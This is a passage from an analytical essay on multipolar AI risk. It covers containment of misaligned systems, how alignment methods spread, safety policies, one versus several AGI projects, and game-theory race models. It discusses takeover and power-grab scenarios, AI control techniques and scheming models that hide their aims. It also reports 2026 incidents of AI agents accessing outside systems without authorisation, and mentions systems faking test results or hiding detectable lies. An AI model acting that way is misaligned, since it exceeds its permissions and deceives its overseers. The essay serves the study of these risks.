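Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. In a step Christiano credits to the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, the humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group pursues influence as effectively as the misaligned AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep about 99% on average. They could do better by cooperating to shut the misaligned AI down. The argument depends on alignment because each group needs AI that is as capable as the misaligned system and uses its abilities for the group. Otherwise, the misaligned system could find strategies that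 the humans could not copy.

Containing other developers' misaligned systems requires only a modest lead, and no group needs authority over anyone else's project. It is harder to ensure that people with aligned systems hold most of the world's resources when misaligned systems appear. One company would probably not hold that much by itself, so either its aligned systems would have to be very widely used or other developers would have to align their systems too.

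Most people care less about the distant future than a misaligned AI might, so they will spend resources that the AI would invest. Christiano wrote that this may give the AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works afterwards. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected in a comment on the post that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value.

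The size of the loss depends on whether the advantage occurs only once. If a single advantage doubles the misaligned systems' holdings, their share grows from 1% to about 2%. If their holdings instead double every year relative to everyone else's, their share will exceed half in under seven years. Containment therefore depends less on whether misaligned systems get a good start than on whether something lets them keep growing faster than everyone else.

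Dai also suggested what that something could be. An AI that respects its user's wishes may also go along with its user's mistakes, while a misaligned AI can exploit them. People may refuse to let their own AI copy the best strategies if those strategies are too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the instruction he has in mind is closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to an order to start a particular business. The user would let the AI choose the strategy but stay in control of the results. That answers much of the objection if people are willing to delegate so much. Many would be reluctant, which would be sensible as long as they couldn't be sure that their AI was aligned.

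Christiano worries that people will hand their resources to misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He treats strategy-stealing as an assumption one might make for the sake of argument, and he agreed that the research goal of making it true needs a better name. His post is therefore not a prediction that aligned systems will keep control.

The assumption is also about influence, so it fits advantage harms much better than threshold harms. A group with 99% of the resources can expect to win most contests for money, territory or votes, but it can't stop a pandemic by copying the strategy of whoever started it. If a misaligned system with 1% of the resources can release a pathogen that kills most people, 99 other groups aren't protected by being able to release one too. They could threaten to retaliate, but that would deter only a system with something to lose.

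### How much a head start is worth

In a comment on Hadshar and Davidson's essay, the researcher Aaron Scher uses this difference between attack and defence to argue against containment. He compares each project that builds highly capable AI to a draw from an urn of possible systems, some aligned and some misaligned. He claims that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned system of similar strength can prevent, so drawing an aligned system doesn't help much if somebody else draws a misaligned one three months later. He concludes that developers should increase the proportion of aligned balls in the urn and draw as few balls as possible.

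Scher thinks attack is easier for several reasons. Humans die easily and, unlike AI systems, can't be restored. People also care so much about their own and their families' survival that extorting a fairly small number might be enough to gain control. Terrorists and mass shooters often succeed, and assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents in office. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to him to favour the attacker.

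The evidence from assassinations is weaker than it looks, because killing one exposed person is much easier than overcoming everyone who would resist a takeover. Scher accepts that killing all of humanity with current technology would be very hard, and he relies on extortion to explain how a takeover could still succeed. Extortion might work on a few leaders, but other people would have to keep obeying those leaders after learning of the threats. The point about pandemics is stronger, because a pathogen keeps spreading after its release without its maker having to defeat anyone.

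Whether three months is a long time depends on the defence. The inequality for pivotal acts can be turned round so that the follower attacks and the leader defends. If $L$ is still the lead, $A$ is now the time the follower's system needs to prepare an attack and $D$ the time the leader needs to prepare a defence. The defence is ready in time if

$$D < L + A$$

If the leader is three months ahead and an attack takes one month, the leader has four months to prepare. That may be enough to find and repair many software flaws, but it is probably too little to protect billions of people from a new disease. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach approval after scientists had the virus's genetic sequence. A leader preparing for a misaligned system would also have to start before knowing which pathogen it would face. Advanced AI could greatly shorten the design work,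 but manufacturing, trials and distribution would still take time.

In another comment, Scher argues that the leader would have to win this contest many times. He expects superintelligent AI to produce a century of technological progress in five years, including many lethal technologies, and thinks it unlikely that aligned systems could defend against all of them. If there were ten such technologies and the leader had an independent 99% chance of stopping each, it would have almost a 10% chance of failing against at least one.

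This sets the bar high, though perhaps not as high as Scher believes. Some of his examples are speculative, such as nanobots and vacuum decay, a physical process that would destroy the universe as we know it. If a technology can't be built, no defence against it is needed. One defence can also cover several threats, so it is wrong to treat every technology as a separate test. For example, denying a misaligned system computing power would hinder its work on both pathogens and weapons.

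Scher agrees that broad defences of this kind could work, and mentions destroying advanced computing infrastructure, controlling who uses it and for what, and a global treaty banning advanced AI development. He regards them all as forms of centralisation, because somebody has to decide for everyone which systems may exist. Davidson uses "centralisation" more narrowly, for a world in which only one project trains the basic models, and expects that the best worlds with several projects would include regulation. They disagree less than they appear to, because both expect that some authority may have to restrict what other developers do.

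In a reply beneath the essay, Davidson argued that one good project might save the rest just as plausibly as one bad project might ruin everything. Most of the help he describes is sharing alignment methods and evidence, which would prevent other projects' failures rather than contain them. Hadshar's earlier reply to Scher relied more on containment. She worries more about one misaligned system in sole control than about several misaligned systems in a world that also contains powerful aligned ones. Davidson would likewise prefer five projects, two of which have solved alignment, to one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

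That preference assumes a fairly high chance of containment. With a single project, the chance of a good outcome is 40%. With five projects, three of them misaligned, it is the chance that the two aligned projects can contain the other three. Five projects are the better option only if the chance of containment is above 40%, and Scher would presumably put it lower.

Davidson expects the answer to change as AI becomes more capable. He thought that one good project would save the others "by a large margin" at the capability levels of the time and for the next few years. He thinks this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. This fits the distinction between threshold and advantage harms. As long as no system can cause irreversible harm alone, others have time to notice a failure and correct it. After the first dangerous threshold, one failure may be enough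 to cause such harm, even if the leader is still far ahead.

If Davidson is right about the timing, an aligned leader can't rely on containment that works early on. It would have to use the early period to help set up lasting defences and controls before any follower reaches the threshold. Nobody knows how long that period will last, and it may end much sooner for some weapons than for others.

### Whether the leader will be an aligned one

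So far we have assumed that the leader is aligned. Carlsmith's discussion of the number of actors gives a reason to doubt that an aligned leader would stay ahead. Because of the alignment tax, developers who take more risks may improve their systems faster. If careful developers refuse to cut back on safety, the most powerful systems could increasingly belong to the least responsible actors. If they do cut back, they may release systems that fall short of their own standards because they expect a competitor's to be worse.

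Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable. Responsible developers may attract more talent and money. Pharmaceutical companies also compete without abandoning safety, possibly because regulation and liability prevent the worst behaviour. Still, containment requires careful developers to be ahead when it matters, and being careful makes that harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligent AI if the builder uses anything like current methods, because nobody knows how to make such a system safe. In the risk formula, $a$ is then close to 1, and $s$ hardly matters because there is no aligned leader to contain other systems. If they are right, the only success that helps is stopping everyone from building such a system, which is a weakest-link condition. People who accept this view and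 people who accept Scher's may support the same restrictions, but they would respond differently to a breakthrough in alignment. Such a breakthrough would remove Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason for the restrictions, while Scher would still worry about every project that failed to use it.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. The failures involved four developers, including some at or near the front, so they can't be blamed on one careless company or on stragglers. This counts against the assumption that the leader will be safe, at least with current methods. It also fits the earlier suggestion that developers' failures are correlated, although a handful of incidents can't show how strongly.

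The harm stayed limited mainly because people could still detect what the agents were doing and shut them down. The developers controlled the computers their agents ran on and had every reason to stop them. The incidents are therefore encouraging evidence that developers can correct their own systems at this level of capability. They are much weaker evidence about $s$, which concerns stopping a system whose developer can't or won't stop it.

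Carlsmith calls early failures of this kind "warning shots" and hopes they happen while systems are still weak enough to control and researchers have time to respond. But he gives reasons not to count on them. A developer may train away the visible behaviour without changing its cause, so that a system punished for lying learns to avoid only the lies that people would catch. Some developers will also continue despite the warnings. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the many countries and companies involved still haven't solved the problem.

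More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts people would detect and stop. Incidents could then become rarer even if the systems were no better aligned, and a leader might conclude from the decline that it could stop preparing for other developers' failures.

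## Whether other developers adopt a solution that one of them finds

A leader that can't contain the followers' misaligned systems might still protect everyone by helping the followers align them. In the risk formula, this lowers each follower's chance of failure, $b_i$, and leaves the chance of containment, $s$, unchanged. In the earlier example with four followers, the risk without containment was 63%. Suppose the leader shares a method that cuts a follower's chance of failure from 20% to 5%. If all four adopt it, the risk falls to 27%. If one refuses, the risk falls only to 38%. When containment works 90% of the time for each follower, one refusal raises the risk only from 12% to 13%.

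Sharing an alignment method doesn't by itself create a leading-actor condition. Only one developer needs to discover the method, but every developer able to cause the harm has to use it, unless somebody can contain failures.

### From discovery to lasting use

Six things have to happen before a method protects people from the systems of developers who didn't invent it:

1. Somebody finds a method that works on dangerously capable systems.
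2. The finder shows that it works, in a way that outsiders can check.
3. The finder discloses enough detail for others to use it.
4. Other developers can afford it.
5. They adopt it.
6. They keep using it when a competitor is catching up or pulling ahead.

Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. A given follower then has about a 26% chance of getting through all six. If the first four steps turn out the same way for everyone, but each follower goes through the last two independently of the others, the chance that all four followers use the method is only about 7%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a breakthrough could be likely and universal adoption still unlikely.

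The finder controls the first three steps and can make the fourth easier by lowering the cost, but the last two are up to companies that may not share the finder's worries.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is whatever a developer spends or gives up to make a system aligned. Part of it can be one-off, such as the research needed to get a method working. The rest continues for as long as the developer uses the method, and might include extra computing power, slower releases or profitable work that the system turns down. A developer that copies a published method avoids most of the one-off part, so its alignment tax may be lower than that of the developer that found the method.

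Suppose a follower expects its next system to earn $10 billion. It estimates the chance of a serious accident at 10%, or 2% with the new method. An accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $95 billion, so the method saves the company an expected $0.4 billion (8% of $5 billion). If customers would also pay $0.1 billion more for a more reliable system, the company gains $0.5 billion, or 5% of its earnings. It will adopt the method if it costs 2% of earnings, but not if it costs 30%. Society would still benefit from the method at 30%, or $3 billion, because it saves everyone else an expected $7.6 billion.

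Whether a follower adopts a method depends as much on how effective it thinks the method is as on the price. A company that thinks the method would lower the chance of an accident by only one percentage point expects to gain $0.15 billion, so it rejects even the 2% method, which costs $0.2 billion.

In a race, the tax also means lost time. A developer with a three-month lead loses it in ten months if the tax makes it work 30% slower than a follower without the tax, but keeps it for more than twelve years if the slowdown is 2%.

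Companies have a commercial reason to adopt some alignment techniques. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that a system that does what its developer intends is also more useful to the developer, and that the same techniques often both reduce risk and increase usefulness. But the paper also describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but still too dangerous for everyone else.

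The accident costs from the last example show how this can happen. Suppose a system would earn only $1 billion and has a 30% chance of causing an accident. The developer's expected loss from releasing it is $1.5 billion, so it doesn't. A method that cuts the chance to 10% lowers that loss to $0.5 billion, which makes release profitable. Everyone else's expected loss then rises from zero to $9.5 billion. A follower that adopts a cheap but mediocre method could therefore be more dangerous than one that adopts nothing and doesn't release its system.

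### What one responsible company could do

In their exchange beneath *Should there be just one western AGI project*, Scher and Davidson disagreed about how far solutions would spread. Davidson listed three things that a single responsible company could do to change the situation completely. It could find and share a scalable solution to alignment, one that keeps working as systems become more capable. It could produce compelling experimental evidence that standard training methods lead to misaligned, power-seeking systems by default. Or it could develop and share responsible development practices that are safe and commercially viable.

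Scher put the chance that each would meaningfully change catastrophic risk at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively. Each estimate is conditional on the company having already done it. Someone who thought a company had a 20% chance of finding and sharing a scalable solution would have to cut the 75% to 15%.

Scher gave the evidence only 30% because he wasn't sure what would happen after people saw it. Governments might stop other companies from building more capable systems until safety improved, but he counts that as centralisation. Or the evidence might persuade the people running the main projects, which he thought could provide one to three years before open-source developers and others caught up. Davidson expected the evidence to have a larger effect. He thought strong evidence that AI systems scheme, hiding their aims from their developers, would lead every project to look for scheming and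 try to prevent it. Researchers could also experiment to learn what causes it. Scher said this made him more optimistic, although he still expected the evidence to be unclear. The unauthorised access by several developers' agents in 2026 adds to the evidence, but it doesn't establish that standard training produces power-seeking by default.

Scher's main doubt about the scalable solution was whether anyone would share it. Sharing it would give competitors valuable knowledge, and in 2024 he saw little sign that companies were willing to do that. Most of the safety research they published had no direct use in products. His examples included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and research on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

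Davidson thought that sharing would fit many companies' stated missions, but he admitted that they might not share. A company could still gain an economic advantage by proving that its own AI was aligned. Scher compared this to companies advertising their environmental and social record, which only slightly changes what customers buy. He also guessed that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check the proof. Davidson replied that customers gain nothing personally from a supplier's environmental record, but they do benefit from using an aligned system instead of a misaligned one. Most of them wouldn't need to follow the proof, since they could rely on a regulator or a government institute that had checked it.

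Davidson's reply is convincing for faults that customers can see, such as an AI that fakes its test results. But customers wouldn't see the fault in a system that behaves well until it has a chance to seize power, so they would pay to avoid one only if they trusted experts' warnings. A company that finds a solution also keeps its commercial advantage only while competitors lack the method, so customer demand encourages it to find a solution and prove that it works, but also to keep the details secret.

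There can be good reasons for secrecy too. Some alignment findings also help developers build more capable systems, and Guest and colleagues suggest sharing certain findings only with groups working to reduce risk.

### What spread in 2025 and 2026

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI, said in a July 2025 interview that methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback and Anthropic's constitutional AI had become very popular across the industry (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*). In the first method, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The second trains a model to judge its answers against written principles. Karnofsky also mentioned the objection that these methods spread because they make AI more useful, and that they may do little to make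 it safer. If so, their popularity is weak evidence that companies would adopt a method that was purely for safety.

Karnofsky would address the alignment tax by having a developer do the expensive work first, then getting others to adopt the result once it is cheap. He compares this to solar power, which became competitive after years of subsidised research. His example from Anthropic is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder for users to trick a model into giving dangerous help. The company first had to get them to work, then put in even more effort to make them cheap enough for others to adopt easily.

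He also draws on his experience funding farm animal campaigns. Campaigners got many companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He estimated that companies had kept about half of these promises, perhaps more. That rate is good for hens but would be poor protection against a danger that a single company could cause alone.

Written safety policies have spread as well. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Scher complained in 2024 that such policies were weak and that Meta and xAI had none. By mid-2026 both had published one, as had OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But four of the nine companies in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek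 and Mistral, had still not published a full framework. The existing frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits, and xAI had no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Companies had copied the idea of a safety policy more readily than the parts that might restrict them. Imitation may not have been the main reason they published these policies, since legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were also approaching.

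Developers' safety grades differ widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), eight companies' grades for sharing information ran from A− to D−. For existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks, three companies got a D and five failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 index with 2.66 points, equivalent to a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives failing scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek, with Mistral in last place.

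These grades are the judgements of a panel chosen by an advocacy organisation. As eWeek notes, they also combine technical work with governance and transparency, so they don't measure how safely a model behaves. They are better evidence about adoption. If good practices spread easily, we would expect the lowest-graded companies to have copied what the top three had published, but most hadn't.

### Keeping promises under competition

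Anthropic's policy shows how hard the last step can be. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes any commitment to delay depend on competitors. The new commitments cover "highly capable" models, which can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

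The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A single such competitor that can't make a strong safety case would release Anthropic from this commitment. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

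Under the policy, Anthropic will also make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. This is close to the follower's decision in the worked example, except that Anthropic compares its cost with the competitor's instead of with its own expected gain.

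Anthropic justifies the change with the same worry as Carlsmith's, that careful developers will fall behind careless ones. It argues that a developer that paused alone could no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company said this hadn't happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the same conditions and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't promise a pause.

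The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. A company known for caution can set an example by weakening its commitments as well as by strengthening them.

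Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the old policy helped Anthropic's security team get more staff, because the team could point out that it couldn't meet the policy's requirements without them. He thinks such policies work best when the targets are difficult but achievable, and work badly when the only way to comply is to stop. He was already arguing for dropping promises to pause unilaterally seven months before the policy changed.

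Karnofsky's reason was that many AI developers want to race. He thought too many of them don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them, for the main problem to be the one people often describe, in which everyone would rather slow down but nobody dares to do so first. A credible promise to slow down if the others do could solve that problem. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, the developers who want to race would be delighted at their better chance of winning. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

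Karnofsky helped develop these policies, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in concluding that the company should keep competing. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some executives might be more worried than they admit in public. Karnofsky doubted it, but acknowledged that he would look foolish if they had secretly wanted a slowdown. By mid-2026, David Krueger, one of the index's reviewers, was welcoming recent gestures by chief executives towards coordinating a pause or slowdown. These gestures are easy to make, but they suggest that at least some developers might accept a joint arrangement.

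Even so, a few developers who truly want to race would be enough to block universal adoption. An offer from other developers to accept the alignment tax if the racers do too gives the racers no reason to accept it. They would have to want the method anyway, because it is useful or its tax is low, or someone would have to make them use it. Karnofsky himself thinks reaching a low level of risk will take government policy.

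### When the leader is the careless one

The cases so far assume that the leader finds the solution. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers an "irresponsible leader", a company clearly ahead of the others that doesn't take misalignment seriously. A careful follower can't protect people from that company's systems just by aligning its own weaker ones. Shlegeris suggests that the follower should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader can import.

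Someone at the leading company would need to put the research to use. Shlegeris imagines ten employees there who are worried about misalignment and have little influence. They might get 3% of the company's computing power, and their measures must cause the company less trouble than firing them would. He recommends preparing methods now that need few resources, especially control techniques, which aim to stop an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. One team can run many of these without changing how everyone else works.

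He also describes a case where several leading companies have similar ability and some are careless. Concerned employees at a careless company should then focus on preventing it from causing a catastrophe, and leave research that benefits everyone to the careful companies.

Commenters on the essay thought he was too optimistic about the ten employees. One argued that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, though checking records of the AI's activity afterwards might barely do so. The same commenter estimated that the team would probably get about 0.3% of the computing power, but thought that even this would allow some useful work. A careless leader may therefore accept only a much smaller burden than the 2% in the earlier example.

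It is also harder for a follower to pass a method to the leader than for the leader to pass one to a follower. The leader can test its method on older, weaker models before sharing it, while a follower can't test its method on a system as capable as the leader's. The leader may also suspect that a competitor is recommending a method to slow the leader down.

Another commenter suggested that the ten employees might never have access to the most important system. Once AI can do most of the research, the company's leaders could develop their most advanced system in secret with a small, trusted group. They might do this to prevent leaks, or because they planned to use the system to seize power.

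## How the number of frontier projects changes the answer

If only one project in the world can build dangerously capable AI, it is both the leader and the weakest link, so the leading-actor and weakest-link conditions both require that project to succeed. The risk formula then has no terms for followers, and the risk is $a$, the project's own chance of failure.

For power grabs this is only roughly true, because a single project can have several potential usurpers. Its chief executive, the officials who supervise it and the head of state above them might each try to use it to seize power. Most proposals for a single project would also merge only the American or Western projects and leave China's in place.

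With a second frontier project, the leading-actor and weakest-link conditions are no longer the same. The second project adds another chance of misalignment, another group of people who might seize power and another set of model weights that could be stolen, and it gives both projects a reason to hurry. But it also means that people outside the first project have the skill to notice what it is doing, and perhaps the power to stop it.

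### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson weigh these effects in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a rough research note from December 2024. They look at racing, security against theft and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would help much, because regulation could also slow down separate companies, and competition sometimes makes companies safer. For instance, they may scrutinise each other's systems or publish safety research to look more responsible.

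The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen its lead, giving it time to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan. The merged Western project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified its merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

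Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any separate project, no Western competitor able to expose it, and less reason to sell its best systems. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president has time to deal with only a few projects. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but without competitors forcing it to sell access, the project could change that policy. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring such checks.

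A single project has fewer systems to defend and more money and government help for defending them. It is also a more attractive target, so foreign states might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a merger to improve security more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

Their best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain this is. It depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is less than 10%. If a merger cut that risk by a fifth, someone who starts at 10% would see it fall by two percentage points, which a higher risk of a coup could easily cancel out. Someone who starts at 50% would see it fall by ten. They also say they could be wrong if only a merged project can be made secure, if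 regulation can't slow separate companies down, or if China couldn't speed up much in response.

Hadshar and Davidson think the number of projects matters less than how well people design and govern them. A merged project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best. Separate projects could be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Either way, a central body has a say over which systems exist, and several companies sell them.

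### The case for one project, and a deeper objection

People who favour a single project usually want fewer chances for somebody to build a misaligned system (the urn argument) or a decisive lead over China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the second argument, that superintelligent AI would give the first state to build it complete military dominance, so a coalition of democracies has to build it first. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a similar programme for AGI.

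Katzke and Futerman accept these premises for the sake of argument and conclude that such a race would be extremely dangerous. If the American project would give the United States dominance, China has a strong reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it finishes. AI could give that dominance only if it improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers are most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, the people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

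The argument has little force against someone who expects AI to improve gradually, but that person also has less reason to want a crash programme. For everyone else, it shows why merging one country's projects doesn't produce the simple single-actor case, because the other country's project still exists and the merger may have made it more reckless.

Some opponents object even to a project with excellent intentions. They compare it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts people who try to use it for good. They argue that most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others of similar power. The leaders of a project that could take over the world would no longer feel that pressure, and the project would attract people who wanted such power. These opponents also think it would be wrong in itself for everyone else to live at the project's mercy, even if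 it treated them kindly.

They accept that a single project might still be the best option available, and they would worry less about one that belonged to a broad coalition of countries and had the consent of those countries' citizens. They would also worry less if there were several projects, unless the projects colluded. The psychological part of the argument is hard to test on AI companies, but it implies that the chance of somebody attempting a power grab may depend on the number of projects. Simple calculations usually leave out this dependence.

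### Three calculations

All the probabilities here are invented. They are useful for showing which assumptions decide whether one project is safer than several.

Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a lone project. With three projects, they would have to divide their effort and would gain less from each theft, so suppose their chance against each is only 33%. The chance that they succeed at least once is then $1 - 0.67^3$, or about 70%. For three projects together to be as secure as one, each would have to keep its chance of theft down to about 21%.

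This assumes that the three defences fail independently. If all three relied on the same flawed software, the chance would be closer to 33%, and several projects would be safer than one. The danger also depends on which model is stolen. Thieves who rob a lone project get the best system there is, while thieves who rob one of several may get only the third-best project's model. That model may be enough for a threshold harm, so security has a weakest-link condition for harms of that kind, but it is much less useful for an advantage harm.

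Davidson compares five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with one project that has a 40% chance of solving it. The table gives the chance of a good outcome under each condition. It also includes a more realistic case, in which each of the five projects has a 40% chance and nobody knows in advance how many will succeed.

| Condition | One project with a 40% chance | Five projects, exactly two succeed | Five projects, each with an independent 40% chance |
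| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-shot | 40% | 100% | 92% |
| Leading-actor | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Weakest-link | 40% | 0% | 1% |

The 40% in the middle column is based on each of the five projects being equally likely to lead. If the two successful projects are the careful ones, and their care has slowed them down, the true figure is lower.

Under a leading-actor condition, adding followers matters only if it changes how the leader behaves, for example by pressuring it into cutting corners. Under the other two conditions, the number of projects has a large effect, but in opposite directions. But if current methods work either for all five projects or for none, the chance of success is 40% under all three conditions.

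For power grabs, suppose there is a 20% chance that the people who control any given project try to seize power. If there is only one project, nobody outside it has comparable AI, so suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. The risk is then 10%. With five projects, five groups might try, but each faces four others with similar systems. If that cuts the chance of success to 5%, each project contributes a risk of 1%, and the total is about 5%. If it cuts the chance only to 20%, each contributes 4%, and the total is about 18%. In this example, five projects are safer than one only if an attempt succeeds less than about 10% of the time.

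*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives reasons to expect a large drop. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it has the expertise to check its systems for secret loyalties. The army and the civil service would also depend on that project for all their AI, so if the project were compromised, all the AI they use would be too.

Both reasons require the other projects to be nearly as good as the leader. Suppose the leader is so far ahead that a power grab by its controllers would still succeed 50% of the time, while one by any of the four followers would succeed 1% of the time. The total risk is then 10.7%, slightly higher than the 10% with one project. If the One Ring argument is right, controllers without serious rivals are more tempted to try. If their chance of trying is 30% instead of 20%, a lone project's risk rises to 15%.

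Having more projects can raise the risk from misalignment while lowering the risk of a power grab. In the earlier example with four followers and containment that works 90% of the time, going from one project to five raises the risk from misalignment from 10% to 17%. In the more favourable case above, it lowers the risk of a power grab from 10% to 5%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, one project is slightly better, but five are better if containment works more than about 93% of the time. Even in this simple example, whether to merge the projects depends on a difference of a few percentage points in how often containment works, and nobody can estimate that so precisely.

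### Two models of a race

These calculations hold each project's carefulness fixed. Two game-theory models let developers choose how careful to be, and they reach different conclusions about whether more competitors make things worse. They also make different assumptions about whose failure counts.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of precautions $g$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - g$ wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability $1 - g$. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team wins safely. Here $e$ measures the teams' enmity, and at $e = 1$ a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

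Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount times $1/\mu$, and each extra win is worth $ge$ to it. It also makes disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability $1/n$. The gain and the loss balance when $ge/\mu = 1/n$, so each team chooses

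$$g = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if that number is above 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the precautions. The table shows how the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know, using the paper's formulas for two sets of values.

| What each team knows | Two teams, $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | Five teams, $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | Two teams, $\mu=5$, $e=0.5$ | Five teams, $\mu=5$, $e=0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
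| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

When $\mu$ is low, a team can easily win by cutting corners, and adding teams makes the race more dangerous. When $\mu$ is high, the most capable team usually wins. If each team then knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

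Teams are generally less safe when they know more about capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Today's developers can read one another's benchmark scores, so their position is closest to the bottom row. Hiding capabilities would reduce the pressure to race, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to notice when one project is becoming strong enough to seize power.

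A footnote in *Racing to the Precipice* specifies that only the winner's safety matters. The model therefore assumes a leading-actor condition, and extra teams cause harm only by making the eventual winner less careful, which raises $a$ in the risk formula. If followers can also cause a catastrophe after losing the race, the model leaves out part of the danger.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, makes the opposite assumption. Each developer chooses how much freedom to allow its technology, and more freedom makes the product more competitive. Beyond some unknown level of freedom, the technology destroys everyone. The outcome depends on whether the least restrained developer has crossed that level, so this is a weakest-link model, and Polborn presents it as one.

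A developer that is more careful than its least careful competitor loses business without reducing the danger, because that competitor determines the level of danger. So it relaxes its restrictions until they match the competitor's, and in equilibrium all developers are equally reckless. Their level of recklessness depends only on the developer that most wants to win. This matches Varian's result for the weakest-link rule.

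Yet in Polborn's model two competitors are the worst case, and more of them make the outcome safer. Let $\pi$ be the value of winning to the most eager developer, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe, and let $\alpha$ measure how strongly the competition rewards a better product. If the danger rises in a straight line with the freedom that developers allow, the chance of catastrophe with $N$ developers is

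$$p = \left[1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/N}{\alpha\pi}\right]^{-1}$$

With $\pi = 0.1$, so that winning is worth only a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost, the formula gives these risks:

| Developers | Moderate reward for a better product ($\alpha=3$) | Large reward for a better product ($\alpha=30$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

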